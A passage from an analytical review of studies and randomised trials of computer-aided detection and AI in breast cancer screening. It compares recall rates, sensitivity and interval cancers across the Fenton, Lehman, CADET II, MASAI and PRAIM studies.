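A more basic weakness of sequential reading is that it can hardly reveal any harm from CAD. CAD left nine of the 49 cancers in Freer and Ulissey's study unmarked, but the radiologists had already found all nine before they switched on the marks. Under FDA rules, a radiologist must not dismiss a finding because CAD has not marked it, so the second look could add recalls but not remove them. In an ordinary clinic, a radiologist might dismiss a doubtful finding because it was unmarked, and some of those nine cancers might have been missed.

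Radiologists may also search less carefully on the first look when they know that marks will follow, as the non-experts did in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment. CAD would then be credited with some cancers that an ordinary unaided reading would have found. The method also compares only the two decisions, so it does not reveal cancers that the radiologist missed both times.

### Before and after CAD

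Comparing a clinic's results before and after it bought CAD captures any change in how carefully its radiologists search. *Changes in breast cancer detection and mammography recall rates* (Gur, Sumkin and colleagues, 2004) made this comparison for 24 radiologists at an academic practice in Pittsburgh, who read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. Recall rates were similar, and Gur told HealthDay that the technology "did not help in detection" (*Computers No Better at Detecting Breast Cancer*). At about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms, each group would have contained about 230 cancers, so chance alone could have changed the detection rate by nearly 20% in either direction, and the study cannot rule out a gain of 7.6%.

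The study that turned opinion against CAD appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. Joshua Fenton and colleagues collected 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington state. The data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, and all seven used the same product.

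| | Never used CAD (36 facilities) | Before CAD (7 facilities) | With CAD (the same 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
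| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their radiologists recalled nearly a third more women and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Although the study was large, its estimate of sensitivity with CAD was based on only 156 cancers at these seven facilities. The radiologists found 131 of them, about six more than they would have found at the earlier sensitivity.

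Fenton and colleagues also estimated the AUC, which was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. The claim that CAD made radiologists less accurate is based on this statistically significant drop. However, the simple before-and-after figures do not show such a loss. By the formulas given earlier, d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, while the criterion *c* fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Radiologists at the seven facilities seem to have become more willing to recall women, with little change in their ability to tell cancers from normal tissue.

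The AUC estimates come from a model that also used data from the 36 other facilities and adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists. The adjustments may have revealed a real loss of accuracy, or they may have been incomplete. The rise in false alarms is better established because it appears with or without the model.

More recalls might be worthwhile if they helped radiologists find enough extra cancers. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports the researchers' estimate that, for each additional cancer diagnosed, 156 women would be recalled unnecessarily and 14 would have an unnecessary biopsy. This is about eight times as many recalls per additional cancer as in Freer and Ulissey's study. By the rough calculation given earlier, American radiologists act as though a missed cancer is about 140 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, so they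 might consider this close to a fair exchange. But the estimate depends on the small gain in detection being real.

Changes in detection with CAD also differed by type of cancer. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant, but their directions are consistent with which cancers CAD marks most reliably. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that CAD marks 98–99% of cancers that appear as calcium specks, as DCIS often does. It marks 75–89% of cancers that show other signs, and sometimes only half.

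### The critics' case

Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, collected responses from radiologists and industry. Andy Smith of Hologic, which owned the manufacturer of the software, objected that the facilities with and without CAD served different women. Those at the 36 facilities that never used CAD were older, had denser breasts and had gone longer since their last mammogram, and their radiologists were more experienced. These differences are a good reason to doubt the AUC comparison, but they do not explain why false alarms rose at the seven facilities that adopted CAD, where the patients and radiologists changed little.

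Trends over time are a more serious problem for the before-and-after comparison. *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving, study shows* (2010) reports that sensitivity rose from 71.4% to 83.8% and specificity fell from 93.6% to 91.7% in six registries of the same consortium between 1996 and 2004. If the periods before and after CAD were on average two or three years apart, these trends alone would raise sensitivity by three to five percentage points. That could account for the entire gain in sensitivity at the seven facilities, but it would account for only about a fifth of the three-point fall in specificity.

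Critics also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, that excluding the first three months made no substantive difference, and that the effects did not fade over time. But the 38 radiologists at the seven facilities each read an average of 821 mammograms with CAD, which would have included only about four cancers. They saw thousands of false marks and had very few chances to learn when a mark was worth following.

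Critics also objected that the manufacturer had since updated the software, and they disputed what the results meant. Stephen Feig, a radiologist, considered the extra DCIS found with CAD a benefit because he expected most of it to become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these tumours might grow too slowly to cause harm, or that mammography without CAD might find them in time. Tommy Cupples, who had published favourable research on CAD, complained that the study did not measure whether CAD found cancers when they were smaller.

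### Tumour size, and a practice that did well

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) addressed Cupples's complaint with a much larger set of records, covering more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities in seven states from 1998 to 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities used CAD, for an average of 28 months. After adjustment for differences in patients and other factors, CAD was associated with 13% lower odds of a correct negative reading and 6% higher odds of detecting a cancer if there was one, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

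CAD did not clearly benefit women with invasive cancer. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports a mean tumour size of 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after it. The share of invasive cancers found at the earliest stage was 60% before and 58% after. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms fell from 3.6 to 3.2, but this probably reflects changes in who came for screening, because the difference disappeared after adjustment.

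The false-positive rate rose from about 8% to 9%, a smaller change than in 2007. Fenton and colleagues assumed that radiologists used CAD for every mammogram once their facility had adopted it. If radiologists sometimes did not, CAD's true effects, good or bad, would be somewhat larger than estimated.

Fenton told Yee that radiologists in daily practice may not use CAD as carefully as those in a study with a strict protocol. Evidence from a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, suggests that very experienced users may do better. *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms* (Gromet, 2008) reviewed 231,221 mammograms from 2001 to 2005. The practice used double reading until 2003, when it changed to one reader with CAD. The same nine radiologists did the first reading under double reading and all the readings with CAD. Each had read an average of 13,201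 mammograms with CAD, according to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008).

| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Cancers missed per 1,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 0.94 |
| Double reading | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 0.61 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 0.45 |

Radiologists using computer-aided detection (CAD) found only 2% more cancers per 1,000 women than the first readers alone, with almost no increase in recalls. A single reader's measured sensitivity was nine points higher with CAD, but mainly because the practice knew of fewer missed cancers.

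Part of the reason is probably how misses came to light. In the double-reading years, each cancer that the first reader missed and the second found counted against the first reader. After 2003, there was no second reader, so a missed cancer would have counted only if it was diagnosed later, within the follow-up period.

Comparing CAD with double reading avoids this problem. Sensitivity did not differ statistically significantly between the two, and the recall rate was significantly lower with CAD. The Charlotte records therefore support using CAD in place of a second reader better than they support the claim that it greatly improves a single reader's sensitivity. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* tested CAD as a replacement for the second reader in a randomised trial.

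Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies of CAD in screening, which found a significant increase in recalls but no significant improvement in cancer detection.

### Digital mammograms and radiologists who worked both ways

By the time of Lehman and colleagues' 2015 study, digital mammography had replaced film and most American radiologists were used to CAD. The study covered 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The mammograms read with CAD included 2,520 cancers, compared with 156 in Fenton's 2007 study.

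| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Of these differences, only the increase in DCIS was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Lehman and colleagues also calculated a partial AUC, which covers only the range of false-alarm rates observed among the radiologists. It was 0.88 without CAD and 0.84 with it, a statistically significant drop.

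The most troubling result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. After adjustment, their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% CI 0.29 to 0.97). Specificity was about one percentage point higher with CAD, so they may have been slightly stricter about calling a mammogram positive. But if d′ had stayed the same, that change would have reduced sensitivity only to about 88%.

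Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between sites. Many of the 107 radiologists read with CAD at one site and without it at another. In the study as a whole, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD were taken a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. Cancers have less time to grow over a shorter interval, so they may be harder to see. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% when the last mammogram was about a year earlier and 88% when it was more than two years earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this interval, but other differences between sites may have remained.

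The 107 radiologists also read relatively few mammograms without CAD, only 45,990. These would have included about 225 cancers at the rate for all mammograms read without CAD, so the difference between missing 10.4% and 16.7% of them is about 14 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and they note that radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

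### Thousands of false marks for each extra cancer

Lehman and colleagues explain with simple arithmetic why CAD is hard to use well. They start from the most optimistic claim, that it raises detection by about 20%. Radiologists who find four or five cancers per 1,000 women without CAD would then find five or six with it. But the software would put two to four false marks on each woman's mammogram, so radiologists would have to examine and reject 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer.

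*Screening mammograms* reported a smaller gain of eight extra cancers in 21,349 mammograms, or about one in 2,700. At two to four false marks per mammogram, there would be roughly 5,000 to 11,000 false marks for each extra cancer.

NIH's summary of Fenton's 2007 study gives a ratio of about 2,000 false marks for every cancer that CAD marks, which seems too high. If CAD marks four of the five cancers among 1,000 women and makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, it makes 500 to 1,000 false marks for each cancer it marks. The 2,000-to-one ratio is more plausible if it counts only the cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss, since they learn nothing new from correct marks on the others.

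The recall rate can rise even if radiologists act on very few false marks. At three false marks per mammogram, screening 1,000 women produces 3,000 of them. If a radiologist rejects 99%, the remaining 30 could lead her to recall up to 30 more women, almost exactly the increase at Fenton's seven facilities. To keep to 20 recalls for each extra cancer, as Freer and Ulissey's radiologists did, she would have to reject more than 99% of the false marks and still accept the correct mark on a cancer she had overlooked.

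### More false alarms or more misses

Fenton's 2007 study and Lehman's 2015 study both found lower accuracy with CAD, but the mistakes appeared to differ. Radiologists in Fenton's study recalled more healthy women when they used CAD. Lehman's study found about the same number of these recalls with and without CAD, but radiologists who read mammograms both ways may have missed more cancers when they used it.

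If radiologists acted on the software's marks too readily, that would explain the extra false alarms. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's coauthors and an adviser to the software's manufacturer, blamed the number of false marks. Radiologists may have been reluctant to dismiss them for fear of lawsuits, since a patient's lawyer could point to a mark that the radiologist had rejected.

Overreliance on CAD would explain the extra misses. In Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Lehman suggests that radiologists may depend too heavily on CAD and ignore suspicious lesions it has not marked. D'Orsi had warned radiologists in 2007 not to change a reading from positive to negative because CAD had not marked the lesion.

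The size of the loss gives a rough test of this explanation. Suppose CAD left a quarter of cancers unmarked and did not affect detection of the rest. Overall sensitivity fell by two points in Lehman's full comparison, which would require detection of unmarked cancers to fall by eight points, close to the seven-point loss in Taplin's reader study. Among the 107 radiologists, overall sensitivity fell by 6.3 points, which would require detection of unmarked cancers to fall by about 25 points. Reliance could plausibly cause the smaller loss. The larger loss would require either a much stronger effect in clinics than Taplin measured or some contribution from chance and differences between sites.

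Users might also make the two mistakes at different stages, following too many marks when they are new to CAD, then learning to dismiss nearly all of them while still feeling reassured when none appear. The false-alarm results fit this account. The odds of a correct negative reading were 32% lower with CAD in Fenton's 2007 study, 13% lower in his 2011 study and no lower in Lehman's. But software and mammography machines also changed over those years, and neither Fenton nor Lehman found that results changed as the same users gained experience.

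Neither Fenton nor Lehman reported which of the missed cancers CAD had marked, and researchers would need to know this to settle the question. Radiologists did dismiss some correct marks. *CAD vs. radiologist second reads* describes two lesions that CAD had marked but the first reader had dismissed. It also shows a 76-year-old woman's invasive cancer, which every reviewer missed even though CAD had marked the area.

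## Randomised trials in breast screening

In the records from American clinics, patients or radiologists may have differed along with the software. In a randomised trial, chance decides which women's mammograms get the aid, so with enough women the groups should be alike in other respects. Two large trials have reported results. CADET II tested early CAD in England, and MASAI tested current AI in Sweden. Both countries normally use double reading, so both trials compared the aid with two human readers.

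### CADET II: CAD in place of a second reader

Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published the main results of CADET II (the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II) in 2008 as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The two small groups had only 20 cancers between them, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), so nearly all the evidence comes from the 28,204 women in the third group with usable results. Because readers examined these women's films both ways, the trial is in effect a matched comparison of the two methods on the same cancers.

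| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The 227 cancers include only those that at least one of the two methods found, so both percentages are too high. The difference in recalls, about 140 women, was statistically significant, but CAD may not have caused all of it. According to NEJM Clinician, when the two readers disagreed, a third reader or another pair settled the case. This probably removed some unnecessary recalls. Gilbert recommended adding the same step to single reading with CAD.

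These results are compatible with Fenton's and Lehman's. Fenton and Lehman compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it, whereas CADET II had no group with a single unaided reader. A second reader typically raises detection by 4% to 14%, according to figures that Gilbert's team cited. If that was true in CADET II, one unaided reader would have found 175 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added 7 to 23. A gain near the bottom of that range would be too small for Fenton's 2007 study to detect.

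CADET II also provides something that the American studies lacked, a count of which missed cancers the software had marked. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* reports that CAD marked 80% of the 227 cancers. It had marked 68% of the 29 cancers that only the two readers found, and 84% of the 28 that only the reader with CAD found. These percentages give approximate counts for each method:

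| Cancers found | Marked by CAD (about 182) | Unmarked (about 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, who saw no marks | 158 (87%) | 41 (91%) |
| One reader with CAD | 162 (89%) | 36 (80%) |

One reader with CAD matched two readers on the marked cancers but did slightly worse on the unmarked ones. That difference is only about five cancers, and one person would be expected to find fewer than two anyway, so it does not prove that missing marks made the reader careless. CAD had correctly marked about 20 of the 29 cancers that the single reader missed, so dismissed marks were a more common problem than missing ones. Gilbert's team found no difference in size, visibility or appearance between the cancers found only by two readers and those found only by one reader with CAD, so they could not explain why readers rejected the correct marks.

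In the trial, specially trained radiographers using CAD recalled 5.1% of women, compared with 3.4% for radiologists. The least experienced readers found more cancers when reading alone with CAD than in double reading, but the difference was not statistically significant and they recalled more women.

### MASAI: a score that decides how many people look

MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, tested a more complicated use of software (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

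In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with cut-offs intended to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score in their list of cases before opening the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places and gave each one its own score, but radiologists were supposed to switch these marks on only after reading the mammogram without them. The software also flagged mammograms with roughly the top 1% of scores, and radiologists were told to recall the women with flagged mammograms unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

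Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main results of the two papers are:

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
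| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result (p = 0.002).

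The increase was smaller earlier in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. By subtraction, the rates among the remaining women were roughly 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists later became more skilled with the AI or trusted it more. But this cannot explain why the rate in the control group fell, so at least part of the growing difference was probably due to chance.

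### Whether interval cancers fell

MASAI mainly tested whether women would be worse off with so much less human reading. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method can be and still be acceptable. The new method passes if the data rule out its being worse by more than this margin, even if it is no better than the old one. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women.

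The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the non-inferiority limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that criterion. The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed (82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without) about 41% of the time.

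Many announcements went further. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is correct as a count, but Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* said that AI had reduced later diagnoses by 12%. Gommers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), was more careful, noting that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the reduction non-significant. At these rates, the trial would have needed about 570,000 women for a 12% difference to reach statistical significance.

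The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 vs 89), larger than 20 mm (38 vs 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 vs 59). All three differences are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the categories overlap, and even the largest difference could be due to chance.

### What the rise in sensitivity means

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Radiologists in that group found 76 more cancers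 at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards.

Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening round, when they might have been harder to treat, while others might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity even if just as many women later have an interval cancer. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

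This measure may barely change even when radiologists find many more cancers, as happened with in situ cancers. Radiologists found 68 with AI and 45 without, an increase of about half, but Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives the sensitivity for these cancers as 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so those that radiologists miss rarely become interval cancers and hardly affect the calculation.

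The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about how much earlier detection benefits patients. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of DCIS, the kind least likely to need treatment, did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If AI mainly helps radiologists find cancers earlier that would have grown, they should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to check this.

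### Why radiologists found more cancers

The AI must have changed how radiologists read at least some of the mammograms, because deciding which ones got one reader and which got two could not by itself have increased detection. Every woman in the control group had two readers, while about 92% of those in the AI group had only one. If the AI had only allocated readers, the AI group's readers would have found fewer cancers than the control group's. A lighter workload is also an unlikely explanation for the increase, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which.

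The AI system in MASAI could have affected the results through its marks, its score or the instruction to recall the women with the highest scores. The trial tested all three together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, and may have made more effort with a new system.

The marks could have shown radiologists cancers they had overlooked. They were supposed to stay hidden until the end of the reading, similar to the arrangement in which Kunar's volunteers missed fewer cancers. The instruction to recall may also have helped, although radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the special flag. The roughly 255 women they did recall made up nearly a quarter of all recalls in the AI group.

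The score could have worked by changing the prevalence of cancer that radiologists faced. Hernström and colleagues intended this and describe the aim as a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists miss fewer cancers when they know that cancer is likely and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is unlikely.

A rough calculation shows how large the change in prevalence could be. In the AI group, 3,800 mammograms (7.2%) had a score of 10. If these contained three-quarters of the 338 cancers found, about 1 in 15 of them would show a cancer, compared with about 1 in 580 of the others and 1 in 157 overall. By the formula for β*, the best threshold would then be about 11 times as lenient for the high-scoring mammograms as for an unsorted list, and nearly four times as strict for the rest. Radiologists who adjusted in this way could find more cancers without raising more false alarms in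 total, which matches the trial's results. But marks that helped them find cancers they would otherwise have missed could produce the same pattern.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides better evidence that prevalence affects radiologists. Three radiologists carried out double reading and consensus discussions on 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists did not know how common cancer was in the set. They first worked without AI, then repeated the process with it at least six weeks later.

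| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study with AI | 75% | 14% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall. The criterion *c*, calculated with the formula given earlier, fell from 0.93 in the original screening to −0.21 in the study without AI. But d′ also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3, so prevalence cannot be the only cause. The original readers were different people who could see earlier mammograms and symptom information that the study radiologists did not have. The prevalence of 50% was also far higher than a triage system would normally produce.

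Adding AI moved the radiologists partway back towards the original results. Its cut-off was set for ordinary screening, and the radiologists often dropped their own suspicion when it marked a mammogram negative. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. In MASAI, the high-scoring mammograms all had the AI's top score, so radiologists would have been less likely to drop their suspicion because of the AI. That score and the higher prevalence both encouraged recall.

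### Cancers with low scores

The same reasoning implies a risk for women whose cancers get low scores. In MASAI, a cancer with a score of 7 or less was unmarked, and only one radiologist read the mammogram, knowing that the AI had scored it as low-risk. The experiments and reader studies described earlier suggest that this radiologist would search less thoroughly or demand more evidence. Interval cancers did not increase detectably overall, so any extra misses in the low-scoring group cannot have greatly outnumbered the interval cancers that AI prevented elsewhere. But some women could still have been worse off while others benefited.

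Radiologists using AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40 without AI, which may be a sign of such a loss. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and they were the only main type found less often with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that AI tends to score lobular cancers low.

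Lång's team is now testing how AI affects the radiologists by running the same software on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare how often radiologists recall women with similar scores when they can and cannot see the AI's output. If radiologists using AI miss more of the low-scoring cancers, the team will have to account for those mammograms having had one reader instead of two. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. To do that, researchers would need to randomly assign high-scoring mammograms to radiologists who see only the score, only the marks, both or neither.

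Other studies' results are consistent with changes in human reading having produced the gain in MASAI. Across the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, detection was only 2% higher than with ordinary double reading, and the difference was not statistically significant. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that several studies of AI scores reused decisions that radiologists had originally made without knowing the score. Such studies can estimate how much reading triage would save, but they cannot capture a change in how radiologists read. The software, populations and triage rules also varied, so the comparison with MASAI is only suggestive.

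### Trials without results so far

MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results by January 2026, according to Allegretto. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, groups MASAI with two prospective studies that did not randomly assign women. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that applied different reading methods to the same mammograms, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, AI support raised detection by 13.8% in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The review calculates an average increase of 13% across the three studies but advises against using this average, because they addressed different questions. Germany's PRAIM study is larger than any of the three but was not randomised.

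A British trial called EDITH should provide a much larger test, with a target of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* describes three randomly assigned groups, one with standard double reading and two with AI. In the AI groups, one specialist reads the mammograms with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood. Women in Britain normally wait three years between screens, longer than in Sweden, so more interval cancers should appear and make any difference between the groups easier to detect. Randomised trials have also begun in Norway and Australia, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

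More trials would also show whether the Swedish results apply elsewhere. All the MASAI sites used the same manufacturer's mammography machines and the same AI system, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. They recalled about 2% of women, compared with about 10% in the American data. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the same triage rule would add a second reading for women with high AI scores instead of removing one for everyone else.

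## Current AI in routine medical screening

Several screening programmes now use current AI routinely, and their records cover far more women than the randomised trials do. But mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with AI, so these records raise the same doubts as the early CAD studies. One of the largest studies, PRAIM, also recorded how radiologists responded each time the AI disagreed with them.

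### An alert after a negative reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. Radiologists could use their usual image viewer or one with built-in AI. According to Vara's *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* (2025), the company supplied the AI viewer and conducted the study with the University of Lübeck. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer.

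The viewer labelled low-risk mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opened the images. The AI put 56.7% of all mammograms in this category. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but the viewer did not mark these at first. An alert appeared only if the radiologist judged one of them unremarkable. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

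| AI-supported group | Women |
|---|---|
| Screened | 260,739 |
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the German system's alerts, and one cancer was diagnosed for every 11 alerts. Early CAD produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer detected. The German system had a much stricter cut-off for alerts and gave none when the radiologist was already suspicious.

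Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is probably too strong. One suspicious reader was enough to send a case to the consensus conference, so the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Some radiologists may also have looked less carefully because they knew that an alert would follow if they missed something obvious. On the other hand, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and some of those women may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this with two to three years of follow-up.

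The AI's alert appeared after the radiologist's first judgement, which fits the laboratory evidence that later marks interfere less with the search. But that judgement was not fully independent of the AI, because the worklist had already shown whether the AI had labelled the mammogram "normal". Radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 5,800 of the mammograms labelled normal and 1 in 70 of the others.

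### Radiologists who chose when to use the aid

Radiologists chose a viewer for each case, and some based the choice on the AI's label. These radiologists read the "normal" mammograms quickly in the AI viewer, which listed them separately, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations did not display properly alongside those from other viewers in consensus conferences.

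This habit moved women with a higher risk of cancer into the group without AI. A simple comparison of detection rates would therefore have made AI look less useful than it was. The table separates the mammograms by the AI's classification, and its rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, classed as normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
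| Cancers found, not classed as normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found, all women | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, all women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, classed as normal | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Recalls, not classed as normal | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Recalls, all women | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, all women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues learned of the problem from radiologists during the study and changed their analysis. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability that it would be read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had classed it as normal. They then weighted each mammogram by the probability that it would have ended up in the other group. If one pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 "normal" mammograms, each of those 90 would get a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so the two groups would have equal total weight.

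After this adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Radiologists using AI recalled more women in both categories, so adjusting for the label alone would have shown a recall rate about 28% higher with AI. The increase disappeared only when the analysis also adjusted for which radiologists read each mammogram. This adjustment is sensible because some radiologists recall many more women than others and some hardly ever used the AI viewer. But it means the finding of no increase comes mainly from radiologists who regularly used both viewers.

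Some bias may also remain in the detection result. Among mammograms not classed as normal, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the other group. The AI scored every mammogram in the same way, so the AI group seems to have contained slightly more women with obvious signs of cancer. Weighting by radiologist may have removed this difference. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. However, the confidence interval ran from about −10% to 12%, so a bias of several percentage points is still possible.

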